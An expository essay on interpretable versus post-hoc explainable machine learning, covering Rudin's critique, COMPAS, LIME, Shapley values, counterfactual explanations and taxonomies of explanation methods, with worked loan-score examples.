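Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a linear model fitted to its scores can give weight to race even if COMPAS does not.

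Some explanations don't imitate the model, though. The statement that an applicant would have scored 5 without her missed payment is exactly true of the bank's model, but it can't replace the model because it covers only one applicant. An incomplete explanation can therefore be true of everything it covers, so Rudin's argument shows only that an explanation must be incomplete or wrong.

Rudin answers that an incomplete explanation may leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classification. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so a viewer can't tell from them why the network classified the image as a husky. Her objection is fair for anyone who wants to know how the model reaches its predictions, but the applicant with the missed payment asked a narrower question and got a full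 answer.

### When the stakes are high

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field developed its methods essentially for low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. A badly chosen advert does little harm, but even one false positive may be too many in a bail decision.

Rudin adds that people who rely on a black box and an explanation have two models to troubleshoot instead of one. She also worries about data entry errors, because COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. Many mistakes leave the score unchanged, but Rudin reports that some have determined the outcome of bail decisions.

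These are good reasons to prefer short, public formulas, but they have little to do with whether explanations are accurate. COMPAS is also an awkward example, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin herself thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

A wrong explanation may help engineers find faults even if it is unacceptable as grounds for a decision. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that responded to the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. An engineer can test what an explanation suggests, so a misleading one wastes some of her time, but a defendant usually has no way to test it.

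Rejecting black boxes can also do harm. If a black box detected ten more cancers per thousand patients than any interpretable model, some patients would be harmed by the decision not to use it. Rudin's argument therefore depends heavily on her claim about accuracy.

### Accuracy against interpretability

Rudin calls it a myth that a more interpretable model must be less accurate. Her best-known counterexample is a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

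CORELS chooses the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose three rules misclassify 34% of cases and ten rules misclassify 30%. The totals are 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the algorithm prefers three rules. This formula does assume a trade-off on the training cases, where allowing more rules can never make the best fit worse. But the extra rules may only capture accidents in those cases, and then the longer list predicts new cases no better. Rudin's claim concerns new cases.

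Rudin reports a similar result from a 2018 credit-scoring competition. FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but she and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She found no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes. Interpretability can even improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again.

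Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models to exist. Limited data often allow many different models to predict almost equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a good reason to look for one, but a large set could consist entirely of complicated models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues from the same multiplicity of models that even a faithful post-hoc explanation can be arbitrary. Interpretable models have this problem too, since two equally accurate rule lists could refuse the same loan for different reasons.

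Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept Rudin's point for well-structured data with good features. They expect complex models to be more accurate when the relationship to be learned is complex and the data cover a wide range of values for each variable and are plentiful enough to train such a model. Without these conditions, the added complexity is a hindrance.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable models on 216 real-world data tables. They count sixteen methods, although four of these appear under both regression (predicting a quantity) and classification (here, choosing between two categories).

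| | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 137 | 79 |
| Methods | 9 | 7 |
| Best performance | Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression | Explainable boosting machines, by a small margin |
| Worst performance | Linear regression and its close relatives | Naive Bayes |
| Share of the variation in datasets' difficulty that their characteristics predicted | 64% | 28% |

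In regression, simpler models tended to perform worse even among interpretable ones, and plain linear models did worst. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did well overall but less well on larger datasets. Billa and colleagues tripled its time limit on ten of these datasets with almost no effect, so they attribute the drop to its penalty on long formulas. In classification, most methods performed so similarly that choosing a simpler one often reduced accuracy only slightly. Simpler models could still take longer to compute. For example, an algorithm that searches for optimal small decision trees took about a hundred times as long as the standard one, and its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate.

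Billa and colleagues did not include any black boxes, so their comparison does not test whether black boxes are more accurate. They cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off, but it concentrates on one family, generalised additive models. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would provide the missing evidence case by case. Her stricter proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.

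### Tables, images and text

Rudin makes her strongest claims about accuracy for tabular data made up of meaningful measurements, such as an applicant's income. A single pixel has no meaning by itself, so a short list of weighted pixels would explain very little. She acknowledges that deep networks have brought major gains on images.

For images, Rudin builds the explanation into the network. She and her colleagues trained a network to identify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network scores each species by adding up weighted similarities. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to the sparrow's head and 0.6 to its throat, with weights of 2 and 1, the sparrow scores 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.4. Rudin says that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes the team derived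 them from, but harder to train.

She regards the prototypes and similarities as the model's actual computation, which is true of the last step. But a deep network still calculates each similarity, and the model doesn't show a birdwatcher why two birds' heads were scored as similar.

A word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of the words around it, so a weight for each word summarizes a sentence poorly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attributes this difficulty to training, which normally rewards only prediction and so does not ensure that the variables in an explanation are the ones that drive the output. Post-hoc methods may still succeed, but developers have no guarantee that they will.

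### An additive model with thousands of trees

The explainable boosting machine, which did best in the comparison by Billa and colleagues, is a generalised additive model:

prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for a few pairs of features

Each f is a curve for one feature. The training algorithm builds the curves by repeatedly fitting a small decision tree to the remaining errors and adding it to the model. Billa and colleagues allowed up to 200 rounds, so a model with 20 features could contain 4,000 trees for single features alone. Because each of these trees uses only one feature, software can add up all the trees for income and draw the total as one graph, which people read instead of the trees.

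Most taxonomies reasonably classify the model as interpretable, even though people understand it through graphs drawn after training, which resembles post-hoc explanation. The graphs represent the model exactly, since adding up their values gives its prediction.

Graphs that represent a model exactly can still be ambiguous. Suppose a loan score is f = 2A + B + 2AB, where A stands for a steady income and B for a clean payment record. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the closest additive formula without a pair term is −0.5 + 3A + 2B, which gives −0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 5. Every score becomes correct if we add a pair term that is 0.5 when A and B are equal and −0.5 when they differ. The new formula then gives every applicant the same score as the original, but its income graph shows a steady income adding 3 points, while the original's shows 2, so an applicant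 who sees only the income graph could be shown either number.

### A network paired with nearest neighbours

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe hybrids that combine an opaque model with a transparent one. In one hybrid, a neural network makes the prediction and a nearest-neighbour system retrieves similar past cases to explain it. The developers analyse how the network weights the features and use those weights to measure similarity, so the retrieved cases resemble the new one in the features that most influence the network's prediction.

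Suppose the network rejects a loan application, and the system then shows the applicant three similar past applicants who all defaulted. The network did not use those cases to reach its decision, so the explanation is post-hoc. If the bank instead decided by the majority outcome of those three cases, they would be the basis of the decision. The applicant could see the same screen either way, so classifying the system requires knowing which component makes the decision.

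A related design, deep k-nearest neighbours, looks up training cases using the representations in each layer of a network. It also estimates the "credibility" of a prediction from how well the training data support it. That estimate can alert users to a doubtful prediction, even if they can't follow what any layer does.

### The call to move beyond post-hoc explanation

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), nearly 50 researchers in all, extend Rudin's criticism to much of the field. They criticise post-hoc explanations meant to help end users decide how far to trust deep networks and language models. They do not object to interpretable models, or to developers using explanation tools to find bugs.

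Their central argument is that an explanation that captures what a deep network does is too complicated for users, while one that users can follow misrepresents the network. This argument holds for complete explanations but overlooks partial ones. For example, "You would have scored 5 without the missed payment" is easy to follow and true of the model.

Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice accompanied by explanations lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The explanations may not have contributed to this drop, since the biased advice could have caused it on its own. In another study they cite, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

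*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that post-hoc explanations come from a separate mechanism with "no formal connection to the original model". This fairly describes methods that imitate the model, but some post-hoc methods use gradients, which are computed from the model's own parameters and measure how its output responds to tiny changes in the input.

Afroogh and colleagues want to replace explanations for users with tests by qualified experts, who would certify each system's performance. Like Babic and colleagues, they cite paracetamol as a precedent. They also propose firmer scientific foundations for the field, systems adapted to particular groups of users, and technical research on what happens inside models. Certification alone could miss errors like the pneumonia model's, so certifiers would still need ways to find out what a model has learned.

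*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) had already answered such criticism by distinguishing understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. Critics ask how closely an explanation matches the model, but a scientist may care more about what it reveals about nature. If an explanation suggests that a certain protein is linked to a disease, biologists can test the protein in the laboratory, and a positive result stands even if the explanation described the model badly. Oh requires researchers to admit that their explanations are approximate and to check them against evidence.

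Oh limits this defence to accessible models used in science and excludes generative models. Within that scope, his critics largely agree with him. Afroogh and colleagues accept that feature attributions can suggest hypotheses, and Rudin accepts black boxes as tools for exploring data. The defence is little help to a loan applicant, who cannot run an experiment to check why the bank turned her down.

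## Kinds of explanation for classical models

A bank that keeps an opaque model can choose among several kinds of post-hoc explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify these explanations in the first of their two taxonomies, which covers machine learning in general. The second covers only deep networks. Classical models here are those without layers of artificial neurons, such as tree ensembles and support vector machines.

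The taxonomy first separates model-agnostic methods, which need only a model's inputs and outputs, from model-specific methods, which rely on the internal structure of one type of model. With a model-agnostic method, a bank can replace its model and keep its explanation software. A model-specific method is often faster because it can use the model's structure to reduce the computation.

Some methods are classed as model-specific only because researchers first used them on a particular kind of model. For example, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list one method under tree ensembles. It trains a single, simpler model on random cases that the ensemble has labelled. The method doesn't use the ensemble's internal structure, so it would work on any model.

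### Six kinds of post-hoc explanation

The taxonomy then divides post-hoc explanations into six kinds. The examples below apply them to the loan score f = 2A + B + 2AB, where A is a steady income and B is a clean payment record, and to the applicant who has both and scores 5.

| Kind | What the user gets | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Sentences, or symbols that represent the model's reasoning | How can one put the model's behaviour into words? | "You scored 5 because you have a steady income and a clean record" |
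| Visualisation | A graph or picture | What does the model's behaviour look like? | A plot of the score with and without a steady income |
| Local explanation | An account of one part of the model's behaviour | What does the model do with cases like this one? | "For people with a steady income, a clean record adds three points" |
| Example | Similar or representative cases | Which known cases show what the model has learned? | A past applicant with the same attributes and score |
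| Simplification | A simpler model that imitates the original | What rule does the model roughly follow? | −0.5 + 3A + 2B |
| Feature relevance | A number for each feature | How much did each feature matter? | Income 3, record 2 |

The kinds overlap because "local" describes how much of the model an explanation covers, while the other five names describe the form it takes. A feature relevance score is local if it concerns one applicant and global if it concerns all of them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put LIME, a method described below, under both simplification and local explanation. LIME could also go under feature relevance, since it gives each feature a number.

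Visualisation overlaps with the other kinds of explanation too. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues observe that almost all model-agnostic visualisations display the results of a feature relevance method. They also classify influence functions as feature relevance, although these trace a prediction back to the training data and produce a set of training cases. A clear description of a method has to state its scope and its output separately.

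### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). It fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original one, near a single case. A model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave almost linearly around one applicant. LIME works in four steps:

1. Describe the case by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a document or patches of an image, even if the model itself uses other features.
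2. Switch off random selections of these parts and run the model on each altered case.
3. Give each altered case a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model with at most K features to the weighted results, and show its weights to the user.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the original model, z is an altered case, and z′ represents z as a list of parts that are on or off. The nearness weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original case x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complexity and is infinite for a surrogate with more than K features. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select K features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero,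 and then fit the weights by least squares.

The loan score shows how much the coefficients of a linear surrogate depend on the nearness weights. Suppose the sample contains each of the four kinds of applicant once. Our applicant has weight 1, an applicant who lacks one of her attributes has weight q, and one who lacks both has weight q². The best linear surrogate then gives income 4 − 2q/(1 + q) points and the record one point less.

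| q | Constant | Income | Record | Surrogate's score for our applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.89 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 4.78 |
| 0.1 | −1.65 | 3.82 | 2.82 | 4.98 |

If LIME weights all cases equally, income gets 3 points and the record gets 2. As LIME gives more weight to the nearest cases, these values approach 4 and 3, the points she would lose if she lost only that attribute. The developer probably doesn't realize that setting σ means choosing between these results.

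The width can matter even more for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns at least £40,000 and refuses an applicant who earns £30,000. If LIME samples incomes within £5,000 of hers, the bank would refuse all of them, so income gets a weight of zero. If it samples within £20,000, the bank would approve some of them, so income gets a positive weight. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, likewise warn that local surrogates can give widely varying estimates of importance even when a model has only one variable.

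Random sampling also causes LIME's explanations to vary. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this because distant samples get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, treats sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Running LIME several times with different random samples shows how much a particular explanation varies, but not whether σ was a sensible choice.

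Such surrogates cannot explain some kinds of behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches of the image on and off will not reveal why, because the tone is a property of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered cases and showing the result to the user.

Despite these limits, LIME has exposed faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to distinguish newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It classified 94% of unseen messages correctly, but LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test messages came from the same collection, so the accuracy figure could not have revealed the problem.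 An engineer who finds such words in an explanation can remove them and retrain the model.

### Shapley values

LIME's weights for the loan score need not add up to the score. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, always divides the whole amount. Game theorists use it to share a cost among players who incur it together. In an explanation, the features take the place of the players and the model's output takes the place of the cost. The Shapley value of feature i is

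φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is what i adds to that set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that a feature adds when the features arrive in random order.

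For the loan score, take an applicant with A = B = 0 as the baseline, so that an absent feature has the value 0. Then v is 0 with no features, 2 with income alone, 1 with the record alone and 5 with both. With two features there are two orderings, and each counts for half:

φ(A) = ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (5 − 1) = 3

φ(B) = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (5 − 2) = 2

The Shapley values, 3 and 2, add up to 5, whereas removing one feature at a time gives 4 and 3, which add up to 7. Removal measures each feature's effect when the other is already present, so it credits both with the full two points of their interaction. Adding each feature alone to the baseline gives 2 and 1, which leaves the interaction out. The Shapley value averages the two measurements for each feature, so each receives one of the two points.

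The removal figures are still the right ones for predicting how a score would change if a feature were removed. An applicant who fears losing her job needs to know that her score would fall by 4. If she read the Shapley value as a forecast, she would expect a fall of only 3.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values together with other explanation methods under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. They wanted such explanations to have three properties:

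- **Local accuracy:** the constant and the numbers add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an absent feature gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every situation, its number does not fall.

In the table above, LIME violates the first property because its surrogate gives our applicant 4.5 to 4.98 instead of 5. Lundberg and Lee state that only Shapley values have all three properties. But as worded, the properties also allow a rule that always adds income first, giving income 2 points and the record 3. Excluding that rule requires symmetry, which *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) includes in its list of properties. Under symmetry, features with interchangeable roles get equal credit. If a model awards one point only to applicants with both attributes, each attribute must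 get half a point, whereas the income-first rule would give the whole point to the record.

Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because every extra feature doubles the number of possible sets. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which uses a regression like LIME's but replaces the nearness weights with weights derived from the Shapley formula. For the loan score, these weights force the surrogate to match the baseline and our applicant exactly, so the surrogate's constant must be 0 and its own weights, a and b, must add up to 5. The regression then fits the other two applicants as closely as possible by minimising (a − 2)² + (b − 1)², which gives a = 3 and b = 2. With more features, Kernel SHAP usually samples the sets and gets an approximate answer.

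### What replaces an absent feature

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the Shapley formula needs a rule for calculating v(S). *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes three popular rules. The baseline rule gives absent features fixed reference values. The marginal rule draws their values from the data, regardless of the features that are present, and averages the outputs. The conditional rule averages the outputs over the values that usually occur with the features that are present.

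Suppose that of 100 past applicants, 40 had both a steady income and a clean record, 40 had neither, 10 had only a steady income and 10 had only a clean record. Their average score was 2.3. The applicant who scored 5 can now get four different explanations.

| Rule for absent features | Starting score | Income | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: no steady income, missed payments | 0 | 3 | 2 |
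| Baseline: no steady income, clean record | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Marginal | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 2.3 | 1.45 | 1.25 |

Each row adds up to 5 and applies the Shapley formula correctly. The second row gives the record zero because it compares the applicant with someone whose record is also clean. In the last row, some of the value shifts from income to the record, because 80% of past applicants with clean records also had steady incomes, which makes a clean record evidence of a steady income.

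The conditional rule can credit a feature that the model does not use. If the bank scored the same applicants by f = 2A, the conditional Shapley values would be 0.7 for income and 0.3 for the record. This also happens with real data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) cites a model for predicting mortality that did not use body mass index. The index still had a high conditional Shapley value because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. In a diabetes model that used only three of ten features, Sundararajan and Najmi found non-zero values for the other seven.

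They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such values that a fair model uses a forbidden feature. This is a serious risk if the auditor wants to know what the formula contains. But an auditor looking for indirect discrimination might want correlated features to show up, because a model can use neighbourhood as a substitute for race, and baseline values would then give race a value of zero. Neither kind of value is enough to establish discrimination.

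Conditional values are also hard to estimate, because there may be nobody else in the data with our applicant's exact income. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when no feature value occurs twice, all features get equal credit whatever the model does. One can treat similar values as equal, but in their experiments the results depended on how similar the values had to be. The marginal and baseline rules avoid this problem, but they test the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

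Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional rule but allow two assumptions that make the calculation easier. If the features are independent of one another, the conditional rule becomes the marginal one. If the model is also linear, one can replace each absent feature with its average. The features of the 100 applicants above are not independent, and the loan score is not linear. A report of SHAP values is therefore incomplete without an account of how the software treated absent features.

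Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many versions make the uniqueness result "meaningless". This goes a little too far, since the result still determines how to divide the credit once somebody has chosen v(S). Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the baseline rule, which never credits an unused feature but requires a baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral one, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the explanation. A bank could reasonably choose as its baseline an applicant who just qualifies, because most people who ask about a refusal want to know how they fell short.

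### Counterfactual explanations

Knowing how much each feature contributed to a decision may be of no use to a refused loan applicant. Wachter and colleagues proposed telling her what would have changed the decision: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." A counterfactual explanation like this one states that changing certain features, with the rest held fixed, would have changed the output. It is meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

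There are usually many such statements, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that works. During training, an algorithm holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Here the algorithm holds the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant. It looks for the altered applicant x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real applicant, y′ the desired output and d the distance between the two applicants. The first term penalises missing the desired output. In practice the algorithm solves the problem repeatedly with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′.

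The distance function determines which change counts as smallest. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the median, and adding up the results. Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of pounds to five times their years in their current job, and lends to those who score at least 45. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has just started her job needs 15 more points, so she could earn £15,000 more or stay for three years. If the deviations are £10,000 and four years, the distances are 1.5 and 0.75, so the explanation would be that she needs to stay for three years. If the scaled changes were squared before being added, the smallest change would be to earn £3,000 more and stay for 2.4 years, which is harder to act on. Adding up absolute changes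 tends to produce explanations that alter few features.

Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. They looked for changes to each student's data that would lead to an average predicted grade. For a white student with a GPA of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the method with unscaled distances gave a GPA of 8.4, which is far outside the normal scale. With scaled features, it gave a GPA of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

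Race was coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the first results also contained meaningless values such as 0.3. When the researchers allowed only 0 and 1, every explanation for a black student changed the student's race to white. This shows that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. An explanation that left race unchanged would not show that a prediction was independent of race, because it describes only one way to change the output.

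A counterfactual can be true of the model and still be poor advice. A rejected loan applicant may be unable to raise their income, or the bank may have changed its model by the time they do. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several varied counterfactuals so that at least one is likely to be useful.

Wachter and colleagues place counterfactuals outside all earlier taxonomies because these explanations describe how a decision depends on external facts rather than the model's internal logic. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, however, classify methods for generating them under feature relevance. This is a poor fit, since the output is an altered case and not a score for each feature. Explanation by example would be closer, although the altered case is invented.

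Despite the title of their paper, Wachter and colleagues used the model's internals in their experiments, because their search algorithm followed its gradients. The person receiving the explanation doesn't see the gradients, but an outsider without access to them would need another search method. So would anyone working with a tree ensemble, whose output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps.

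### Permutation importance

All the methods so far can explain a single prediction, but a developer may want to know which features a model needs in order to be accurate overall. Leo Breiman proposed a way to measure this for random forests, a type of tree ensemble in which each tree learns from a random sample of the training cases. The cases left out of a tree's sample can be used to test it. Breiman shuffled the values of one feature among these cases and measured how much the forest's error increased. Shuffling preserves the range of values but breaks their connection with the outcome.

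Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, apply the idea to any prediction model and express it as a ratio:

model reliance = expected error with the feature scrambled / expected error without scrambling

If shuffling applicants' incomes raises a loan model's error rate from 10% to 25%, the model's reliance on income is 25/10, or 2.5. A value of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the error rate.

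A feature can have nonzero Shapley values but no permutation importance. Suppose a model adds points for the first letter of an applicant's surname, which is unrelated to repayment or the other features. Shapley values will credit the letter because it changes the score. Shuffling the surnames doesn't change the expected error, because the shuffled letters are no less relevant to repayment than the originals, so the reliance is 1. A developer who used only permutation importance would miss the letter's arbitrary effect on applicants.

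Correlated features are a problem here too, because shuffling one of them can create unrealistic applicants. If a model uses both monthly and yearly income, shuffling one leaves most of its information available in the other. Fisher and colleagues therefore also define a conditional version, which measures how much a model relies on information that only the shuffled feature provides.

The ratio describes only one member of a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict almost equally well. Fisher and colleagues call the range of reliance across the set "model class reliance". They used it to study COMPAS, a proprietary system for predicting reoffending, by examining many models that could imitate its scores. They concluded that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the accurate imitations relied on these features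 as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check directly.

### Rules from support vector machines

A support vector machine separates categories with a boundary fixed by certain training cases, called support vectors. The boundary may be a complicated mathematical function, which is an obstacle in fields such as medicine and lending. *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* reviews techniques for turning such a model into readable rules while keeping as much of its accuracy as possible.

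Researchers first sorted rule extraction methods for neural networks into three groups, which *Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Barakat and Diederich, 2005) applied to support vector machines. Decompositional methods build rules from the model's internal parts. One such method clusters the training cases, uses each cluster's centre and support vectors to define a region, and translates the region into an if-then rule. Pedagogical methods use the model to label new cases and train a rule learner on those labels. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) equates "decompositional" with model-specific and "pedagogical" with model-agnostic, so this older classification already contained the first division in the taxonomy by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

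*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* also notes that learning rules from a model's predictions has an advantage over learning them directly from the data. The model can label any combination of features, including combinations that never occur in the training records, so the rule learner has as many cases as it needs. Those extra labels show what the model would predict, but they may be wrong.

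Barakat and Diederich developed an eclectic method. They train a support vector machine, then replace the true labels of its support vectors with the model's predictions. A decision tree learner derives rules from these relabelled cases. They tested the rules on four sets of medical records, measuring fidelity as the share of test patients for whom the rules gave the same answer as the model.

| | Hepatitis | Diabetes | Heart disease | Breast cancer |
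|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vectors | 15 | 85 | 87 | 19 |
| Rules | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Test patients | 73 | 211 | 77 | 208 |
| Accuracy of the model | 83% | 95% | 74% | 83% |
| Accuracy of the rules | 85% | 93% | 82.5% | 82% |
| Fidelity | 96% | 92% | 88% | 91% |

The rules are impressively short, but some of the accuracy figures are weaker than they look. In the hepatitis training data, 48 of 59 patients belonged to one category. If the test patients were similar, always predicting that category would have been right about 81% of the time, only about four percentage points below the 85% accuracy of the single rule.

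For heart disease, the rules were 8.5 percentage points more accurate than the model they came from. The two disagreed about roughly 12% of the patients. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one is right whenever they disagree, so the rules must have been right in about six of every seven disagreements. A hospital would do better to use the rules instead of the model, but they are misleading as an explanation of it, because they hide many of its mistakes from the doctor who needs to know about them.

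### Which kinds researchers used for each type of model

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also recorded which kinds of post-hoc explanation researchers usually applied to each family of models. Their findings reflect the literature as of 2019.

| Family | Usual kinds of explanation in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Tree ensembles | Simplification, feature relevance |
| Support vector machines | Simplification, local explanation |
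| Multi-layer neural networks | Simplification, feature relevance, visualisation |
| Convolutional networks, used mainly for images | Feature relevance, visualisation |
| Recurrent networks, used for sequences | Feature relevance |

Among model-agnostic methods, they found simplification and feature relevance about equally common, and visualisation less common. For support vector machines, the work on simplification was on average much older than the work on local explanations, and none of the studies they reviewed was more recent than 2017. They suggest that this is because deep learning had displaced support vector machines, or because researchers already understood them well enough. Most studies of tree ensembles concerned forests, and few dealt with boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

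The table counts publications and doesn't show which kind of explanation works best for a model family. It also hides overlaps. For example, LIME appears under simplification, but a user could easily mistake its list of weights for a list of Shapley values.

Researchers have continued to study Shapley values since then. *InstaSHAP* uses interpretable additive models to compute them quickly, while *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* audits the benchmarks used to compare versions of Shapley values in high-stakes settings. Even with faster software, the user still has to choose what an absent feature means.

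## Taxonomies for deep networks

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals explain a model's output for a given input. In a deep network, researchers can also explain the internal representations, which are the intermediate numbers each layer computes from the numbers it receives. These numbers are unlabelled, and training determines what they stand for.

ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture, according to Gilpin and colleagues. It has about 100 layers, each with between 64 and 2,048 channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned filter responds at each place in the image. People can study channels one at a time, although nobody can follow all the operations.

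### Sorting by architecture or by question

The first taxonomy by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sorts methods for deep networks by architecture, the way a network connects its units.

| Branch | How the networks work | Methods in this branch |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer | Each layer combines the outputs of the one before | Rule extraction, integrated gradients |
| Convolutional | Small filters slide across an image | Saliency maps, Grad-CAM, network dissection |
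| Recurrent | The network reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory | Relevance propagation, attention over past events |
| Hybrid | A network works together with a transparent model or a store of knowledge | Retrieval of similar past cases |

Grouping methods by network architecture is convenient for an engineer who knows which network she has. But the convolutional branch also separates methods that trace an output back to the image from methods that study what the layers have learned in general. The recurrent branch separates methods that examine an existing network from methods that change its design.

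Gilpin and colleagues make divisions like these the basis of their whole scheme.

| Class | Question | Methods in this class |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | Why does this input lead to this output? | Proxy models such as LIME, decision trees, rule extraction, salience maps |
| Representation | What information does the network contain? | Studies of layers, single units and directions |
| Explanation-producing | How can developers build a network that is easier to explain? | Attention, disentangled representations, generated explanations |

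They compare an explanation of processing to a program's execution trace, the record of the steps it took on one run. An explanation of representation is like a description of the program's data structures, the forms in which it stores information. The small network that reproduces the bank's loan score illustrates both:

h = max(0, A + B − 1)

score = 2A + B + 2h

For an applicant with a steady income (A = 1) and a clean record (B = 1), the trace is h = 1 and a score of 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Of the four kinds of applicant, only those with both attributes have h = 1, so h represents "steady income and clean record". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues suggest that developers choose a method as programmers do, according to the kind of information they need to find a fault.

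The analogy with a trace overstates how much the processing methods reveal, because a real trace lists every step exactly. LIME does not examine the network's internal steps, and a salience map (also called a saliency map) only summarises which parts of the input mattered. Gilpin and colleagues themselves call some of these explanations "admittedly non-representative of the underlying decision processes".

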